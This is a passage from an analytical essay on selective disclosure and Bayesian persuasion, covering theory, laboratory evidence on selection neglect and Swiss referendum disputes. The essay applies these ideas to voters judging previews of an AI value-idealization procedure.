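An experiment that measured only the average change in people's opinions could miss the effect of that coordination entirely. In the nine-voter example, each voter receives good news in 60 of the 90 situations whether the previews are public or private, and the good news moves her belief by the same amount in both cases. But private previews raise the chance of approval from 67% to 93%, because the publisher spreads the misleading ones across more votes.

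## Can rational voters infer what was left out?

In most of the models so far, the publisher fixed its preview policy before it knew any results. A publisher could instead run its simulations first and then decide what to reveal. If everything it says must be true, voters may be able to work out what it withheld, because a publisher with good news would want to share it.

### Silence as bad news

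The classic version of this argument, in Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), concerns a seller with a closed box of between 0 and 100 apples. He knows how many there are and can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers will pay only for the smallest number of apples consistent with what he says, so he does best to give the exact number. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) likewise finds that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

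By this reasoning, if a preview gave average well-being but left out the worst-off tenth, voters would assume that the worst-off fared as badly as was possible given that average. The publisher would gain nothing by choosing what to leave out, and a law against lying would be enough to protect the vote.

Grossman limits the argument to statements that are easy to make and easy for a third party to check. A doctor can't easily explain a contribution to ulcer research to a patient, who might need four years of medical training to understand it. The claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is easy to make but hard to check. Fully describing a simulated future with billions of lives is more like explaining the doctor's research than stating a count of apples. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists other reasons why unravelling can fail: disclosure may be costly, senders may be unable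 to prove exactly what they know, and receivers may be unsure what a sender could disclose.

### When the answer can only be yes or no

A seller with seven apples has a reason to prove he has seven rather than six, because buyers will pay slightly more. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that this incentive can disappear when the receiver has only a few options. If voters will approve both an excellent output and a mediocre one, the publisher of the excellent one gains nothing by proving how good it is.

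Suppose outputs score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The fallback is worth 60, and a voter says yes if she expects the output to score at least that much. Without a preview she expects 50 and votes no. The publisher knows the exact score and says "at least 20" whenever that is true. The voter then expects a score halfway between 20 and 100, which is 60, and votes yes. A publisher with a score of 95 could prove it but wouldn't win any more votes by doing so. If the score is 10, the publisher can't truthfully make the statement. The voter therefore approves 80% of outputs, twice as many as with full disclosure, and half of those she approves are worse than the fallback.

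Even a publisher that could commit to a policy in advance could not do better than 80%. Titova and Zhang prove that this holds generally when the receiver has two options and outputs vary continuously. A rule that statements must be true can therefore give the publisher as much power as commitment does.

Voters would do better if they were more suspicious. If they took "at least 20" to mean exactly 20, they would vote no, and a publisher with a score above 60 would have to reveal it to win. Only publishers with lower scores would still make vague statements, so the voters' suspicion would be justified. Titova and Zhang show that, for this reason, an equilibrium with full disclosure always exists. The theory allows both outcomes and doesn't predict which would occur.

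This suspicion is easier to maintain than the promise, discussed earlier, to vote no unless a preview left no doubt, because a voter who believes the score is low has no reason to vote yes. In an election, however, the suspicion blocks approval only if enough voters share it. If a majority accepted a preview of "at least 20", publishers with high scores would have no reason to reveal more, and the suspicious minority would underestimate those scores.

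Publishers have less room to be vague when there are few kinds of output. The prosecutor in the earlier example needs an investigation that incriminates only 3/7 of innocent defendants. If he already knew who was innocent, he would want to use the incriminating evidence against all of them. The judge would then ignore it and convict only on proof of guilt.

A detailed simulation can remove this limit. Titova and Zhang show that, in a choice between two options, the sender can do as well without commitment as with it if each case has a label that matters to no one but that he can make true statements about. In the earlier example of a 20-year preview, the year when trouble starts can serve as the label. "Nothing goes wrong in the first 20 years" is true of every acceptable plan and 3/7 of the unacceptable ones. A publisher that already knows how the plan will end can say this whenever it is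 true and win 60% of the time without committing to anything.

Putting several procedures on the ballot might not restore unravelling either. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives a policymaker choosing among a few alternatives as another case in which senders may be able to withhold information.

### Two true statements that both win

In the earlier example of three voters and three plans, the publisher won every time by tossing a coin to decide which of two plans to rule out. It could do the same without commitment, even if it already knew the output, because either true statement wins two votes. Titova and Zhang's model has only one receiver, but there too a sender without commitment will choose at random only between statements that serve him equally well. The prosecutor would not follow his policy without commitment, because it sometimes requires him to give up a conviction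 he could have won.

Reading silence as bad news is also harder here, because the missing fact is bad news for one voter and good news for another. After "not c", voters A and B both know the publisher is hiding which of them will lose. The procedure would fail if everyone took "not c" to mean plan a, because B and C would vote no, but voters have no more reason to suspect plan a than plan b.

### Nothing to show, or nothing good to show

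Unravelling also requires voters to know that the publisher has results. Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which the sender may have no evidence, so a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

Hiding unacceptable results helps a publisher most when voters already lean towards yes. Suppose a voter starts out 80% confident that a procedure's output is acceptable, and votes yes if she is at least 60% confident. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that the publisher has simulated the procedure, and knows it would publish only an acceptable result. In 100 such situations, the publisher releases 40 acceptable results and stays silent in the other 60. In 50 of those 60, it hasn't run a simulation, and 40 of the 50 outputs are acceptable. In the remaining 10, it is hiding an unacceptable result. When the publisher is silent,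 the voter therefore still thinks there is a 67% chance (40 in 60) that the output is acceptable, and she votes yes. In 10 of the 100 situations, she approves an output that the publisher knows is unacceptable.

If the voter thought the chance of a simulation was above 62.5%, silence would lower her belief below 60% and she would vote no. Voters who know whether a simulation took place can therefore protect themselves without seeing its result.

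### The best of ten runs

Voters may know that a publisher has run simulations without knowing how many. Suppose a good procedure gives an acceptable output in 80% of runs, a bad procedure does so in 20%, and voters think there is a 30% chance that the procedure is good. If the publisher runs it once and the output is acceptable, voters should raise that estimate to 63%, because out of 100 procedures, 24 good ones and 14 bad ones would produce an acceptable output.

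If the publisher secretly runs the procedure ten times and shows the best result, almost all of the 30 good procedures will produce at least one acceptable result, but so will about 62 of the 70 bad ones. The same preview should then raise voters' belief that the procedure is good only from 30% to 32%.

| Number of runs | Good procedures with an acceptable run to show | Bad procedures with an acceptable run to show | Correct belief after seeing one |
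|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 53% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 47% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% | 32% |

If a favorable preview is the best of three or more runs, the correct belief that the procedure is good is below 50%. A voter with a threshold of 0.5 who mistakes the best of ten runs for a single run will vote yes 92% of the time. About 68% of her approvals will go to bad procedures, though she expects only 37%. By the *p*/*t* formula, no publisher could get a voter with the same threshold who reasoned correctly to vote yes more than 60% of the time.

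A misled voter may still read what she sees with care. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a receiver who processes the displayed evidence carefully but ignores how advocates selected it. The paper proves that this receiver acts exactly like someone who applies Bayes' rule but believes the selection did not depend on the results. Similarly, the voter's arithmetic would be correct if the publisher had run the procedure only once.

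A voter who knows about the problem but not the number of runs has to average over the possibilities. If she thinks one run and ten runs are equally likely, an acceptable run should raise her belief to 41%, so she votes no. That protects her from a publisher with ten runs but is unfair to one with a single run, whose evidence would have justified a yes vote.

### Offsetting voters' suspicion

A publisher can sometimes overcome this suspicion by using a stricter test. Arieli and Stewart study a sender who runs every test in secret, while the receiver knows only the probability of each possible number of tests. Their example fits a voter with a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75. The publisher chooses a test that every acceptable output passes, runs it as many times as possible and shows a pass if there is one.

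If the publisher can run the test twice on average, it should choose a test that unacceptable outputs pass 20% of the time. Taken at face value, a single pass would raise the voter's belief to 83%. Allowing for hidden repeats lowers her belief to exactly 75%, and she votes yes. If the publisher can run the test ten times on average, it needs a test that fewer than 5% of unacceptable outputs pass. A pass then looks stronger at face value, but her belief is still 75% once she allows for the extra repeats.

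In both cases the publisher wins two-thirds of the time, the same as if it could commit to a policy. The voter isn't fooled, but she learns no more than she would from a publisher that could commit.

This strategy requires that the publisher can run at least one test. If it might be unable to run any, it can't win quite as often, because it will sometimes have no test result to show when an output is acceptable.

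### One announced run and some secret ones

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a case between full commitment and complete secrecy. The sender announces one experiment and publishes its result, but can then run others in secret and publish only the results it likes. They mainly compare the sender to drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run more after a drug is approved. Merck, for instance, delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

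Whether suspicion harms the sender depends on what the sender could gain from secret experiments. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't get a better response by proving any of the possibilities that the belief leaves open. When a more optimistic receiver always responds more favourably, and the sender's best announced experiment leads only to credible beliefs, the sender can keep the full advantage of commitment in some equilibrium, whatever the receiver thinks about secret experiments.

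Dai and colleagues say the prosecutor meets this condition. They don't discuss ratification votes, but the condition also holds for a yes-or-no vote. After a favourable preview the voter votes yes, and the publisher can't improve on that. After an unfavourable one she is certain the output is unacceptable, so no later evidence can change her vote. The publisher therefore gains nothing from secret runs, and a voter with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 still approves 60% of the time.

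This conclusion depends on unfavourable previews being conclusive. In the example with ten runs, one unacceptable output still leaves about a 10% chance that the procedure is good. A publisher that had announced that run would have a reason to try again in secret, so the conclusion doesn't carry over directly to a simulation this noisy.

### Adding a limited trial to the ballot

Suspicion can hurt the publisher more if voters have a third option, such as a limited trial. In the main example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver has three options, which here can stand for rejection, a trial and full adoption. The publisher's payoffs are 0, 2 and 3, respectively. Voters reject the procedure if the chance of an acceptable output is below 1/3, choose a trial if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and adopt the procedure if it is above 2/3.

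If voters start with a 0.2 prior that the output is acceptable and there are no secret runs, the publisher's best preview raises their belief to exactly 1/3 in 60% of cases, which wins a trial, and lowers it to 0 in the rest. But after winning a trial, the publisher would want to run a more revealing simulation in secret. It could publish the result and win full adoption if the simulation proved the output acceptable, and otherwise say nothing and keep the trial.

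Suppose voters think there is a 50% chance that the publisher can do this. Out of 30 procedures with a favourable first preview, 10 have acceptable outputs, and the publisher would prove this for five of them. When no proof appears, only five of the remaining 25 are acceptable. Voters' belief that the procedure is acceptable falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and they reject it, even if the publisher never had a second run.

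The publisher then has to offer stronger evidence from the start. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, describes a similar case in which a professor wants a pay rise. The dean initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. She will give a small rise if the chance reaches 40% and a big one if it reaches 80%. If the professor couldn't run secret experiments, he would choose evidence that won him the small rise half the time. Because he can, the dean suspects that he has hidden a bad second result, and the same evidence no longer wins him the rise.

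The professor's best choice is now an experiment that all good research passes but only 1/16 of bad research does. A pass wins him the big rise, so he has nothing to gain from a second experiment. Lou says the professor succeeds 40% of the time, but the probabilities in the example give 20% + 80%/16 = 25%. The professor does worse than before, and the dean gets better evidence because 80% of the research she rewards is good, compared with 40% without the suspicion.

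A third option doesn't always weaken the publisher, though. In an example that Titova and Zhang take from earlier work, the sender already knows an output's exact score on a scale that can be read as 0 to 100. The receiver chooses the middle option if she expects a score of at least 33 and the top one if she expects at least 67. Every score is equally likely, and the sender values the top option three times as much as the middle one. If he groups scores above 44 with those between 17 and 23, he gets the top option 62.5% of the time, compared with 33% under full disclosure. He needs only true statements to do this, and he does as well as he could with commitment. The receiver doesn't have to worry about secret experiments because the sender knows the score from the start.

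### Why knowing the number of runs helps the publisher

In Dai and colleagues' model, the publisher loses its advantage only if voters are unsure enough about how many simulations it can secretly run. If voters know it can run exactly three, the publisher can run three uninformative simulations and publish them all. Voters then know nothing is missing, and the publisher gets the full benefit of commitment in every equilibrium. If voters are almost certain of the number, the publisher still gets nearly the full benefit in at least one equilibrium.

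The publisher could still design the first run to reveal only enough information to win the vote, as it could with a public register of simulations.

Dai and colleagues also find that if voters can never rule out one more secret run, there is an equilibrium in which the publisher reveals everything. In it, voters assume the worst about anything the publisher hasn't proved, much like the suspicious voters who took "at least 20" to mean exactly 20.

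Arieli and Stewart's main result seems to contradict the finding that a graded choice can weaken the publisher. They find that a sender who cares only about the receiver's decision can always keep the full advantage of commitment, even with many options, as long as it can run at least one test. The two papers differ on how the receiver responds to unexpected evidence. For their main result, Arieli and Stewart allow her to dismiss it, even if it is conclusive. The publisher in the trial example would then gain nothing from a secret proof, so voters would have no reason to suspect one. Dai and colleagues require her to accept conclusive evidence. When Arieli and Stewart add this requirement, their condition for such a sender matches Dai and colleagues'.

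Voters would probably accept a conclusive proof, which favours the second version for a ballot with a trial option. In a simple yes-or-no vote, the publisher keeps its advantage under either version.

### What selected data can reveal

A publisher that releases hundreds of runs instead of one could still have deleted others. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies a sender who can drop observations from a large data set but can't invent any. The receiver doesn't know how much data the sender started with. The sender's best strategy is to delete observations until the rest look like a complete data set from a better situation.

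A good procedure that succeeds in 80% of runs gives about 80 acceptable outputs and 20 unacceptable ones in 100 runs. A publisher with a bad procedure that succeeds in only 20% of runs can run it 400 times, get about 80 acceptable outputs and 320 unacceptable ones, and delete 300 of the failures. The 100 runs it then publishes are genuine and match the good procedure's proportions. Because 20 failures remain, the data don't look selected. Gao concludes that nobody could detect such omissions from the published data alone, without some idea of how much data there should be.

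In this case, a bad procedure needs four times as many runs to imitate a good one, because the good one is four times as likely to produce an acceptable output. Whether a sender can manage the imitation therefore depends on computing power. Gao finds that selective disclosure helps senders who have a lot of data and a poor case, and harms honest senders with little data. In one example, a forecasting algorithm is equally likely to be good or bad, and a sender with a bad one needs 1.5 times as much data to imitate a good one. Given the spread of data sizes that Gao assumes, a sender with a good algorithm but less than a third of the maximum amount of data publishes all of it. But the receiver's belief that the algorithm is good still falls from 50% to 31%, because so many small data sets that look honest were selected from larger ones. A sender with a good algorithm and more than two-thirds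 of the maximum can prove that the algorithm is good, because no sender with a bad one could have enough data to imitate it.

Gao's model returns to full disclosure as the receiver's uncertainty about the amount of data disappears. In the model of Dai and colleagues, by contrast, the sender regains its power to persuade when the receiver knows the number of experiments. The results differ partly because Gao's sender can't choose what to test, while theirs can design an experiment that reveals only part of the truth. Gao's receiver also responds to small changes in belief, so vagueness hurts the sender, as it does the apple seller.

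Jiang studies senders who can hide only the beginning of a record. A new hedge fund trades with its own money before it opens to investors, and can later leave out its earliest returns. However long a record the fund shows, investors can't rule out that it omitted worse early results. A publisher of previews would be in a similar position if it dismissed its early runs as the work of a faulty version. Jiang finds that funds sometimes disclose early losses they could have cut, and that investors treat these records no more favourably than shorter ones without the losses. As in Gao's model, including some bad results doesn't prove that a sender has disclosed everything.

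Comparing many publishers may not solve the problem. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) examines when the pattern of published results in a field can reveal selective reporting. In one example, the chance that a researcher reports a result equals the probability, given the data, that the true effect is positive. The published results then look exactly like complete reports from a field with a different range of true effects. Other methods can estimate the minimum number of published studies subject to selection, but the paper shows that published results alone can't set a maximum for how much selection has distorted them. Voters who saw encouraging previews from many publishers might be unable to tell good procedures from selective reporting without records of the unpublished runs.

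## How do people read selected evidence in experiments?

The models so far assume that voters know how a publisher selects its previews and correctly allow for that selection. In laboratory tests, many people don't correctly allow for it, even when the experimenter explains the selection rule and pays them for accurate answers. People playing the publisher also make mistakes, some of which reduce the publisher's influence.

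### Overlooking what is not on the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn on how people read selected evidence. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If they guessed "above", the computer showed them all the remaining numbers above 100, and if there were fewer than three, it added lower ones to make three. If they guessed "below", it did the reverse. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before they started.

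Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that any missing number was 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average. In one round, such participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Those numbers average 130, but counting the two missing ones as 70 each gives an average of 110. The 74 participants in this group answered 119 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and answered 110 on average. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from having to remember the numbers that weren't shown.

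Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for a correct answer, to 1, for an answer that averages only the visible numbers. Over eight rounds, neglect was 0.4 to 0.6 higher in the first group than in the control group, depending on the statistical method. Participants differed widely. Across three versions of the task, 60% were best described as either fully correcting for the missing numbers or ignoring them completely. Only 53% stuck to one approach in at least three of the eight rounds, and 87% of those either fully corrected for the missing numbers or completely ignored them.

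The computer selected numbers that agreed with each participant's first guess, as a news feed might. People who first guessed high ended up with estimates that were too high, and people who first guessed low ended up with estimates that were too low, so many of the errors would cancel out in a large group. A publisher who wanted a yes vote would select in the same direction for everyone, so the errors would add up.

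### Why people overlook it

People might notice that something is missing but be unable to correct for it, or they might never think about it. Enke found more support for the second explanation. When he asked participants directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% got it right. In another version, the computer showed four of eight numbers at random, so participants only had to count each missing number as 100, but they ignored the missing numbers about as often as before.

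Making the visible numbers harder to work with also increased neglect. In two further versions, every missing number was 70 for participants who had guessed "above". The visible high numbers were all 130 in one version and ranged from 104 to 150 in the other. Filling in the missing 70s was equally easy in both, yet neglect was about 0.25 to 0.3 higher in the second. Cutting the number of draws from six to two reduced neglect by a similar amount. People who are busy calculating with the numbers in front of them seem less likely to think about the missing ones.

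If the same is true of previews, a detailed one could make voters less likely to ask about hidden runs. A page of statistics and life stories would give them more to work through, even if every item were true and relevant.

### Silence and survivors

The computer in Enke's task had nothing to gain, but the senders in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) had something to gain and could choose whether to disclose what they knew. If unravelling had occurred, they would have disclosed almost everything. Instead, they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told. How much senders withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average.

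The apple seller from the previous section shows how a little trust stops unravelling. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers assume that a silent seller has 20. Every seller with fewer than 20 then stays silent. Their boxes contain about 10 apples on average, so buyers pay for about twice as many as they get. If buyers keep opening boxes, they may learn to expect 10 apples from a silent seller, then 5, and so on until sellers gain nothing by staying silent. This fits the results of Jin and colleagues, who found the lack of suspicion when receivers did not get repeated feedback.

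People can also misread selected evidence when the selection wasn't meant to mislead them. In an investment game in *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), participants could learn from other people's results. They showed strong selection neglect, which was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Good investors reject weak projects, so the projects that go ahead do better than a typical one. Anyone who judges a new project by that record will be too optimistic. The error was smaller when different investors' information was more closely correlated.

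Something similar could happen with value-idealization procedures. If careful developers abandon those that produce disturbing outputs, the published record will consist mostly of procedures with good outputs. Voters might take that record as evidence about a new procedure that hasn't been screened the same way.

### Publishers who can bind themselves

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego (2019) tested the theory of Bayesian persuasion more directly, with 384 New York University undergraduates. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2. In theory, the sender's best policy is to report "red" for every red ball and half the blue ones,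 so that the receiver guesses red two-thirds of the time.

The sender first publicly announced a reporting policy. Depending on the session, this policy had a 20%, 80% or 100% chance of producing the message. Otherwise, the sender saw the ball and could secretly change the policy. In half the sessions senders could lie about the colour, and in the other half they could only tell the truth or say nothing.

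The table shows how much the senders' messages revealed in the last ten of 25 rounds. The measure is the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an imaginary receiver who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. It is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the colour.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth or silence, predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
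| Truth or silence, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Lies allowed, predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lies allowed, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

As predicted, senders who could lie revealed more when they were bound to their policy, and senders who had to be truthful revealed less. But with full commitment, senders revealed far more when they were forbidden to lie, although the rule was predicted to make no difference.

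Lizzeri and colleagues trace much of this gap to "commitment blindness", their term for senders acting as if they had no power to commit. This mistake had opposite effects depending on whether senders could lie. With 80% commitment and lying allowed, about 30% of policies were to report "red" whatever the colour, which gives the receiver no information. When senders had to be truthful, 33% of policies were to say "red" for a red ball and nothing for a blue one, which reveals the ball's colour.

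The rule against lying helped receivers more than the theory predicts, but partly because students used their power unskilfully. A real publisher could hire economists and test its previews before a vote. Senders were also more skilful when the task was simpler. Lizzeri and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Nguyen in which senders chose from a short list of ready-made policies, and a large fraction chose the best one given how receivers behaved. They also cite two experiments in which senders strategically obscured evidence that receivers could verify. Given what Enke found about complexity, that tactic might work well on voters.

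### Receivers who don't follow Bayes' rule

The receivers in New York were better than those in Bonn at allowing for what they couldn't see. They largely ignored the announced policy when it had only a 20% chance of applying, but their guesses followed it closely when it was certain to apply. When it was certain, they also responded to silence much as they did to a message of "red" that implied the same probability, so they weren't especially suspicious of silence.

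The two tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show why their results differ. One possible reason is that the New York receivers knew what the sender wanted and played 25 rounds with feedback, while Enke's participants faced a neutral computer. People may find it easier to distrust someone with an obvious motive than to remember data that isn't on the screen. If so, voters might discount a company's promises about its own procedure but overlook the runs missing from an apparently neutral institute's report.

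Most of the New York receivers still didn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. They guessed red once its probability passed a personal cut-off, which varied between people. A sender who aimed for exactly 50% would fail to persuade anyone with a higher cut-off, so it was better to leave a margin. Lizzeri and colleagues estimated the best policies against these receivers under full commitment. The correlations they report imply that a sender who could lie should have called about 37% of blue balls red, instead of the 50% in the theory. A sender who had to be truthful should have stayed silent about every red ball and only 21% of blue ones. The ball would then have been red 57% of the time when the first sender said "red", and 71% of the time when the second stayed silent.

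A skilled sender facing real receivers would therefore have had to reveal more than the theory predicts. But the sender still earned more from a policy that hid some of the truth than from full disclosure, so the theory's central result held even though the receivers violated one of its assumptions.

### Messages to a group

These experiments have one receiver at a time, so they can't show whether a publisher could assemble a majority as Alonso and Câmara describe. *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) tested public and private messages to several receivers. Public messages were the most persuasive overall, and they worked best when each receiver had more reason to act if others did, as the theory predicted. When each had less reason to act if others did, public and private messages were equally persuasive, contrary to the theory.

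In the voting models, private previews can win elections that no public preview could. Ziegler's result casts doubt on whether people would respond to private previews as precisely as those models require. But his receivers wanted to match or avoid each other's actions, whereas voters usually care about the result, not about voting with others.

In an earlier version of his study, Enke showed participants the answers of two others who had seen the same selected information, then let them change their own answers. Most kept their original answer, even when the others disagreed. Discussion between voters may therefore help mainly when someone has seen a preview that the others haven't. If everyone has seen the same selected preview, the few who think of the hidden runs may not persuade the rest just by stating a different conclusion.

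### Which way the errors push

Neglect gives the publisher more power than the theory predicts. In the earlier example, a publisher secretly runs a procedure ten times and shows the best result. A voter who correctly accounts for the hidden runs believes there is a 32% chance that the procedure is good, while a voter who thinks there was only one run believes the chance is 63%. If neglect of 0.5 puts a voter halfway between the two, she believes the chance is about 48%. With a threshold of 45%, she votes for a procedure that she would reject if she accounted for the hidden runs. This estimate is rough because Enke measured people's estimates of an average, not their beliefs about a procedure.

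Either side can benefit when voters ignore unpublished results. An opponent who ran the same procedure ten times and published only the worst result would gain in the same way as a supporter who published only the best. If both sides do this, voters who ignore what is missing may be swayed most by whichever side can run the procedure more times.

Voters who underreact to evidence are harder for the publisher to persuade. Take a voter with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 who moves only half as far as the evidence justifies. A preview that should raise her belief to 50% raises it to 40%, and she votes no. To get her approval, the publisher needs a preview that justifies a belief of 70%. By the *p*/*t* formula, it can produce one at most 43% of the time (0.3/0.7), whereas it could persuade a voter who updates correctly up to 60% of the time. The stubborn voter also does better than the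 one who updates correctly, because the publisher has to reveal more to persuade her, and her approvals are right 70% of the time instead of 50%.

This protection can also make her reject good procedures. If she moved less than about 29% of the way, even proof that the output was acceptable would leave her below 50%, and she would reject every procedure. General distrust has the same effect on an honest publisher, because voters discount its evidence as if it were selected.

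An electorate would probably include some people who make each kind of error. Under majority rule, the publisher could aim a selected preview at the voters who overlook what is missing and give up on the stubborn ones. If approval required nearly every vote, the publisher would have to persuade the stubborn voters too.

### Feedback, practice and a one-line hint

In one version of Enke's experiment, 75 people first completed six extra rounds. After every two rounds, they saw the true averages next to their own estimates, and what they would have earned. They still neglected the missing numbers as much as people without this practice. They could see from the feedback that they were wrong, but not why, and an error in any one round could have been bad luck.

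Jin and colleagues' findings give more reason for hope about repeated feedback, but a ratification vote would happen only once, and voters could learn the true output only after the AI had started to act on it. Voters could practise on smaller decisions or invented cases, but they might not then remember to ask about hidden runs in an unfamiliar preview.

Enke got a better result with a simple hint, a line in the instructions and on the decision screen telling participants to pay attention to the numbers they had not been shown. Median neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, so the hint seems to have helped many people a great deal but left others making large errors. The voter in the middle often decides an election, so the median may be the better guide to the hint's effect on a vote. In the example with ten hidden runs, neglect of 0.1 would leave a voter's belief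 at about 36%, so a voter with a threshold of 45% would correctly vote no.

The hint helped because many participants, unlike the voters in the theory, hadn't already allowed for the selection. They also knew how many numbers were missing and could easily work out a reasonable value for each, but a voter warned about hidden runs may not know how many there were or how bad they were.

### From numbered balls to unfamiliar values

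Enke's participants could earn up to €18 for an accurate estimate, and much more would depend on a ratification vote. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but effort alone may not be enough. Participants who took longer neglected the missing numbers less, but the link was weak. Even if the extra time caused the improvement, Enke's figures imply that someone who completely ignored the missing numbers would need about four more minutes per estimate to get it right, and the average time was 48 seconds. A single vote is also very unlikely to change the result of a large election, so each voter has little reason to take that long, however much the result matters.

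Most other differences suggest that voters would do worse. The experimenters told participants the selection rule and all the probabilities, and Enke made sure they understood them, whereas voters would know neither. Enke expects selection to be much harder to correct for outside the laboratory. But a real campaign would have opponents and journalists who could keep asking what was missing, which might have the same effect as his hint.

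The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how far previews would move a real electorate. It seems safer to generalize the pattern that some people correct for missing evidence, others ignore it, and a reminder can prompt people who ignore it to correct for it.

None of the experiments covers a voter who doesn't know what she would find acceptable. A participant who guesses the colour of a ball knows that a correct guess is worth $2, and nothing the sender says can change that. But a preview of an unfamiliar future might change both what a voter expects that future to be like and how much she likes it.

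In the earlier example, a voter scored an acceptable output at 100, an unacceptable one at 0 and the fallback at 60, so her threshold was 0.6. Suppose a moving life story leads her to score the unacceptable output at 40 instead. Her threshold falls to (60 − 40) / (100 − 40), or about 0.33. If her prior is 0.4, she now votes yes, although her belief about which output the procedure will produce hasn't changed.

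She may have learned something true about her own values. If she was unsure of them and treats the story as evidence, Bayes' rule still applies, and she can't expect every story to push her in the same direction. But if the story changes her taste, Bayes' rule doesn't limit how stories can move her. A publisher could then prepare several previews that all make her more willing to accept the output, and wouldn't have to publish unfavourable ones to keep the rest convincing. An experimenter would also struggle to tell whether she had made a mistake, because there would be no correct answer to compare with hers.

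## What do real votes and AI rankings show about selected information?

In the experiments, only the researchers knew what participants weren't seeing. Outside the laboratory, opponents, journalists and courts can look for missing information but may find it too late. Voters, AI users and doctors have had to rely on information that someone else counted, tested or chose.

### The couples missing from a tax vote

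In February 2016, Swiss voters considered an initiative against the "marriage penalty", the extra tax some couples pay because the state taxes spouses jointly. In the official brochure, the government told voters that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-earner couples and some pensioners. The initiative lost by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152, according to The Swiss Times' *Federal Court has overturned federal vote for the time being*. It won 16.5 of the 23 cantonal votes, according to Swissvotes' *Initiative «No to the penalisation of marriage»*, but it also needed a majority of voters.

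In June 2018, the government admitted that the true number was about 454,000. Officials had forgotten to count affected couples with children, according to Swissvotes. The Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in April 2019, which Swissinfo describes as a first for the country's direct democracy. In its summary of the ruling, the Swiss Federal Tax Administration says the false figures in the brochure seriously infringed voters' freedom and the principle of transparency.

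In a statement quoted by The Local, the court said a different result was possible, given the narrow margin and the seriousness of the irregularities, but it didn't find that the error had changed the result. The initiative would have passed if about 27,500 people, or 0.8% of those who voted, had switched from no to yes. But some voters might have switched from yes to no, because relief for 454,000 couples would also have cost the state more.

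The initiative never went to a second vote because its sponsors withdrew it. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2020) rejected complaints from people who objected to the withdrawal. The marriage penalty ended only after a later referendum on taxing spouses individually, which Deloitte's *Switzerland abolishes marriage penalty in historic referendum* describes.

The brochure contained an error rather than a deliberate selection, but two more words could have made the false statement true but selective. If the government had written that the penalty affected 80,000 two-earner couples *without children*, many readers would still have underestimated the total, and someone checking only for false statements would have found nothing wrong. The court might have objected anyway, since it also criticised "incomplete detail" in the government's information. But the court was judging a government's official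 information, and a company that published previews might not have the same duty to voters.

### A faulty forecast and a reform already in force

A later Swiss dispute is more like a preview because it concerned a forecast. In September 2022, voters approved a reform that set the retirement age at 65 for women and men. It took effect on 1 January 2024, according to SVA St. Gallen's *Stabilisierung der AHV (AHV 21)* (2025). In August 2024, the Federal Social Insurance Office announced a fault in its projections of the pension system's finances. The Greens and the women's section of the Social Democrats asked the court to annul the vote. blue News' *Federal Court decides on ballot on women's retirement age* (2024) reports their argument that voters had relied on incorrect figures and so hadn't made an informed decision.

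According to Töny (2024), an outside inquiry found no actual errors in the formulas, but concluded that the office had built them into its model without enough methodological care. The inquiry cleared the office of carelessness in its work and of announcing the problem too quickly or too slowly. The office's director had already resigned. A simulation of a value-idealization procedure could be similarly difficult to review, because every part might pass inspection while the whole still gave a misleading forecast.

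The court unanimously rejected the complaints in December 2024. It reasoned that nobody could foresee all the consequences of revoking the reform, according to blue News' *Federal Court declares higher retirement age for women valid* (2024). The Swiss Times also describes an earlier case in which the court dismissed a complaint about a tax reform because the reform was already in force.

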